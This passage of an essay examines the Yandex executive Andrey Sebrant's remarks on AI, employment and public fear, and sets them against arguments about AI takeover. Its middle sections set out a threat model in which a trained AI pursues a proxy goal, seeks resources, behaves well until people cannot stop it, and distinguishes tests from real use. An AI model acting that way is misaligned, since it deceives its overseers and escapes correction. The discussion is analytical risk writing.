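Aikanysh Orozbaeva of the software firm Embedika told *Izvestia*, in *Эксперт предупредила о новой проблеме рынка труда из-за развития ИИ* (2026), that AI was taking over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn, and asked where future experts would get their practice. Student projects are one possible answer, which strengthens Sebrant's case for practical projects, although he didn't give this reason himself. In November 2026, rb.ru's *В России предложили создать центр прогнозирования трансформации профессий* (2026) reported a proposal for a centre that would tell universities which specialists will be in demand in 10 to 15 years. The centre will miss the most exciting occupations if Sebrant was right that nobody has yet conceived of them.

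Sebrant took from the investor Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* the idea that a technology passes from an age of discovery, which depends on brilliant individuals, to an age of implementation, which depends on large numbers of entrepreneurs, engineers and product managers. He added that engineers were fairly plentiful but entrepreneurs and product managers were in "dire" shortage, and that no university could train an entrepreneur. In his view, a team of prize-winners without an entrepreneur would at best publish an article or win a Nobel Prize.

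Sebrant borrowed the title of an exhibition by the artists Ilya and Emilia Kabakov, *Not Everyone Will Be Taken Into the Future*, and said that entrepreneurs were the people who would feel comfortable in that future. This partly explains who would be left in his 2019 firm. It offers much less to the call-centre operator, who would need a talent that Sebrant said nobody could teach, and it is hard to reconcile with his low opinion, two years later, of most startups.

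## Fear of machines and the question of AI takeover

In his 2017 lecture, Sebrant responded to talk of artificial intelligence enslaving humankind by pointing out that people already use it every day in search engines, spam filters and card payments. According to ITMO.NEWS, he said the entire electronic payment system would fail without self-learning systems.

This is a sensible reply to someone who imagines AI as something alien that will arrive one day. It does little to reassure someone who fears what later systems might do, because a spam filter only sorts mail and has no plans. The payment example supports this fear, because if payments would stop without these systems, people can no longer simply switch them off, and more capable machines could become just as hard to do without.

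Sebrant also suspected that vanity was behind some of the fear. He said that people see themselves as the apex of evolution, and that arguments about whether a computer can think usually end with someone pointing out that people have souls and prefrontal cortexes while machines have only silicon. But people who fear powerful AI mostly agree with him that silicon doesn't stop a machine from outthinking a person, and they fear AI for that reason.

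### The argument for expecting a takeover

An AI takeover is a future in which AI systems gain power over people and people cannot take it back. The argument for expecting one starts from how companies make AI systems, and it applies to systems that are better than people at planning, persuasion and programming. Developers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour that scores well, not by writing a goal into it, and many different goals can produce the same good scores. For example, a system rewarded when users approve of its answers might learn to seek approval instead of trying to help. The two goals look alike as long as users can tell good answers from bad ones.

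Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to interfere. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to seek all three, and to behave well until people can no longer stop it, even if it doesn't hate anyone. According to ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the podcast *Hard Fork* that something very powerful and indifferent to you generally destroys you, on purpose or as a side effect.

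Critics dispute every step of the argument for an AI takeover. A model trained on human writing may pick up human values along with the language, and it may do a job well without having goals beyond it. Intelligence alone doesn't give machines power, since they depend on factories and power stations that people run. Weaker systems may also misbehave early enough to give a warning. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover is inevitable, but none of them rules one out.

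Many people in the field take the danger seriously. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over the risks of superintelligent systems, according to Korabelov.info's *AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A resignation is evidence of sincere worry but doesn't show that the worry is correct. Still, if, as Sebrant argued, technology workers forecast better than outsiders, their fears deserve some weight.

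People in his part of the world were also discussing the subject early. Vardanian, an engineer who had left physics to work on AI infrastructure, gave an interview on AI safety in 2018 at a meetup on ITMO's campus (Vardanian, 2025). The meetup was for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated these risks for years.

### Kahneman's gods and the boss with a list

When ITMO.NEWS asked Sebrant in 2018 why even young people distrusted the technology, he blamed myths and, somewhat apologetically, journalists, who he said turned every machine fault into a world-shaking event. He then described a recent conversation with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002. As Sebrant retold it, Kahneman believed that the people who protest most against machines making important decisions are making gods of them, because they expect a machine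 to solve, quickly and without error, problems that people have struggled with for decades.

This is a good diagnosis for everyday mistakes. If a doctor misses ten tumours in every hundred and a machine misses six, someone who rejects the machine because of the six is holding it to a standard that no doctor meets. But the comparison works only when people can count the errors and recover from them, and they could do neither after a takeover. The takeover argument also requires only that the machine be better than the people trying to stop it, not that it be faultless.

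Sebrant's complaint about the press is partly fair, since it reports crashes but not the many safe journeys. But press coverage doesn't explain the fear of takeover, which researchers were discussing long before newspapers covered it much.

In the same interview, Sebrant gave an example of what he considered bad management. A company builds a machine-learning system and proves that it works very well, but the boss insists that it choose only from a list of decisions he has approved. Sebrant asked what the point of building it was. In a factory he is probably right, because the list may remove most of the system's benefit. But a list of permitted actions is also one of the simplest ways to limit what a powerful system can do. If every manager drops the list because the machine has done well so far, people could gradually lose control without any machine seizing it.

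Another Russian speaker, Aleksandr Khomyakov, separated the two fears more clearly at a Moscow seminar. HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising* reports the view that people needn't worry about an uprising "just yet", given what AI could then do. The nearer threats were badly trained AI in important fields and attempts to use AI to control people's lives. Sebrant's point about godlike accuracy is relevant to the first threat but doesn't help with the second, which a more accurate machine might make worse.

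### Three hundred dimensions

The interviewer suggested that people distrust neural networks because they are black boxes: people can use their results, but nobody can readily explain how the networks reached them. Sebrant said this, too, was a psychological issue, and he expected the networks to become even more complex. He gave the example of Yandex's search engine, which assigned every query a semantic vector, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

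A toy version needs only three numbers. Suppose they measure, from 0 to 10, how far a query concerns travel, saving money and gardening:

| Query | Travel | Saving money | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap flights to Sochi | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| budget air tickets Black Sea | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| when should I prune apple trees | 1 | 2 | 9 |

A search engine can measure the distance between two queries by subtracting their numbers column by column, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. The first two queries have no word in common, but the distance between them is only √(1 + 1 + 0), or about 1.4. The distance from the first to the third is √(64 + 36 + 64), or about 12.8. The search engine can therefore treat the first two as nearly the same request.

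Yandex described its real system in much the same way when it introduced its Palekh algorithm. Yandex had converted the words of billions of queries into groups of 300 numbers and placed each document in the same space, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Yandex Palekh Algorithm Catches The Long Tail With Machine Learning*. It counted a document as relevant if it lay near the query. Neural networks still supplied just one of 1,500 ranking factors, according to Search Engine Land's *Yandex launches new algorithm named Palekh to improve search results*. In 2015, Yandex had begun placing pictures and text queries in a common space, which let it compare a photograph directly with a phrase.

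The arithmetic is the same for 300 numbers as for three, but 300 dimensions are impossible to picture, so intuition stops helping. Two directions picked at random fall within ten degrees of a right angle about one time in six in ordinary space, but more than 99 times in 100 in 300 dimensions. A vast number of unrelated meanings can therefore stay apart, which is useful for search.

The columns also have no names. In the toy table a person chose "travel" and "gardening", but in the real system training sets the numbers, and a topic such as travel may be spread over dozens of them. Sebrant mentioned both difficulties but emphasized the first, that no human brain can conceive of an object in 300 dimensions. The lack of names matters more, because a bank that scored borrowers on 300 named factors could still tell a customer that a missed payment led it to reject the application, without anyone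 having to picture 300 dimensions.

Sebrant then compared neural networks to smartphones. He had asked his audience whether they understood the wave function of the electron, on which their phones depend. Very few people do, he said, and the others don't mind as long as the phone works. But the engineers who design a phone's chips do understand the physics, and they can calculate how a transistor will behave before anyone makes it. The engineers who train a large neural network can't work out from its numbers what it will do with an unusual request, so they have to test it.

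Anaesthetics would have made a better comparison. Doctors used them for well over a century without agreeing on how they worked, because experience showed when they were safe. That is a respectable defence of black boxes in medicine, but it assumes that a treatment behaves in use as it did in the trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that AI models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which a drug can't do, so good test results are weaker evidence about a model than about a drug.

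Sebrant thought that explaining why a machine gave a particular result for a particular query might take about a year of work. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the steps inside an LLM. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. Tracing a short prompt took hours rather than a year, but the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It can help researchers study a model, but it explains too little to certify that the model has no hidden aims.

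### A driverless Prius in Las Vegas

By early 2019 Sebrant had moved from explaining fear to describing how to overcome it. He told his audience to think like artists, because engineers' thinking alone could not deal with fear of the unknown. He said statistics about drone safety would not help, and journalists would go on "peddling horror stories". Yandex had therefore learned "to work with people's emotions".

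His example was a driverless car. According to ITMO.NEWS, three Yandex specialists bought a Toyota Prius in Boston, drove it to Las Vegas, converted it in two weeks and spent another two teaching it to drive around the city. During the CES electronics show, they e-mailed Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer on YouTube, and invited him for a ride. ITMO.NEWS dates this to CES 2018, but Yandex (2019) dates both the rides and Brownlee's video to CES 2019. The company's announcement of the demonstration (Yandex, 2019) also says the team acquired the car locally, which seems to conflict with a purchase in Boston.

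The method seems to work. In Pulse Nigeria's *I rode in a self-driving car for the first time*, Mark Matousek of Business Insider wrote that he would probably have forgotten the car was driving itself on a 4.3-mile loop if he hadn't been watching for faults. But a pleasant ride is very weak evidence of safety. Yandex carried dozens of passengers on routes it had chosen in advance, with an engineer in the front passenger seat, so the rides probably totaled a few hundred miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a car many times more dangerous than a human driver would almost certainly have passed the same demonstration and calmed its passengers.

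Sebrant said that Uber, Tesla and Google had tested their cars for years without winning the public's trust, because they seemed unable to talk to people as people. A simpler reason for distrust in Uber's case was that one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

### "Our society will change"

Questions about robots enslaving humanity bored Sebrant, but he had more to say about people who want to stop technology altogether. In an interview around 2021, he told ITMO.NEWS that he had heard respected intellectuals at several Western conferences call for every effort to halt Facebook, Google and programming in general, or society would change forever. "Well, they are right – our society will change," he said. In his view, they wanted to preserve society no matter what, although it no longer fitted the current stage of the economy.

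They reminded him of the Marx–Engels–Lenin Institute in the Soviet Union, where he had heard that communism was the pinnacle of human development and that only small improvements would follow it. He found it amusing that people so pleased to have dealt with communism now talked in the same way about liberal democracy. He doubted that there were any pinnacles. (The idea that a society must fit the stage of its economy is itself a rather Marxist one.)

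Sebrant was right that there is no reason to assume the present social order is final. But people can oppose a particular change without thinking the present is perfect, and "society always changes" could be used to excuse any change, good or bad. His historical cases also differ from an AI takeover because people remained in control. When farmers left the land, people still ran the resulting society and could repair some of the damage. If society never returns to an earlier state, as Sebrant believed, people should be especially careful about a change that might take away their power to make decisions.

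His remark that no feudal thinker could have described developed capitalism is a reason to doubt anyone who is certain of catastrophe. It is equally a reason to doubt his own assurance, in 2017, that machines were "not enemies, not rivals, not competitors". Someone who can't foresee the outcome has no grounds for confidence that it will be good, and ignorance is a reason to go slowly when one of the possible outcomes is permanent. Going slowly also has drawbacks, such as medicines that arrive later, and how much delay is justified depends on how likely a disaster is, which Sebrant's argument from feudalism doesn't help us estimate.

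### The pause letter and after

The day after the ITMO meetup of March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, and Emad Mostaque, the head of an AI company. Sebrant's reply to the conference intellectuals doesn't apply to these signatories. Several of them built AI for a living, and they wanted to suspend one kind of training temporarily, not to keep society as it was.

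Sebrant says nothing about such dangers in ITMO.NEWS's report on the meetup. In his English-language talks and interviews, he doesn't comment on the letter, existential risk, or the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He may have discussed all three in Russian, on TechSparks or the podcast. The abstract of his October 2024 lecture at the University of Belgrade doesn't mention risk either, but it is only four sentences long.
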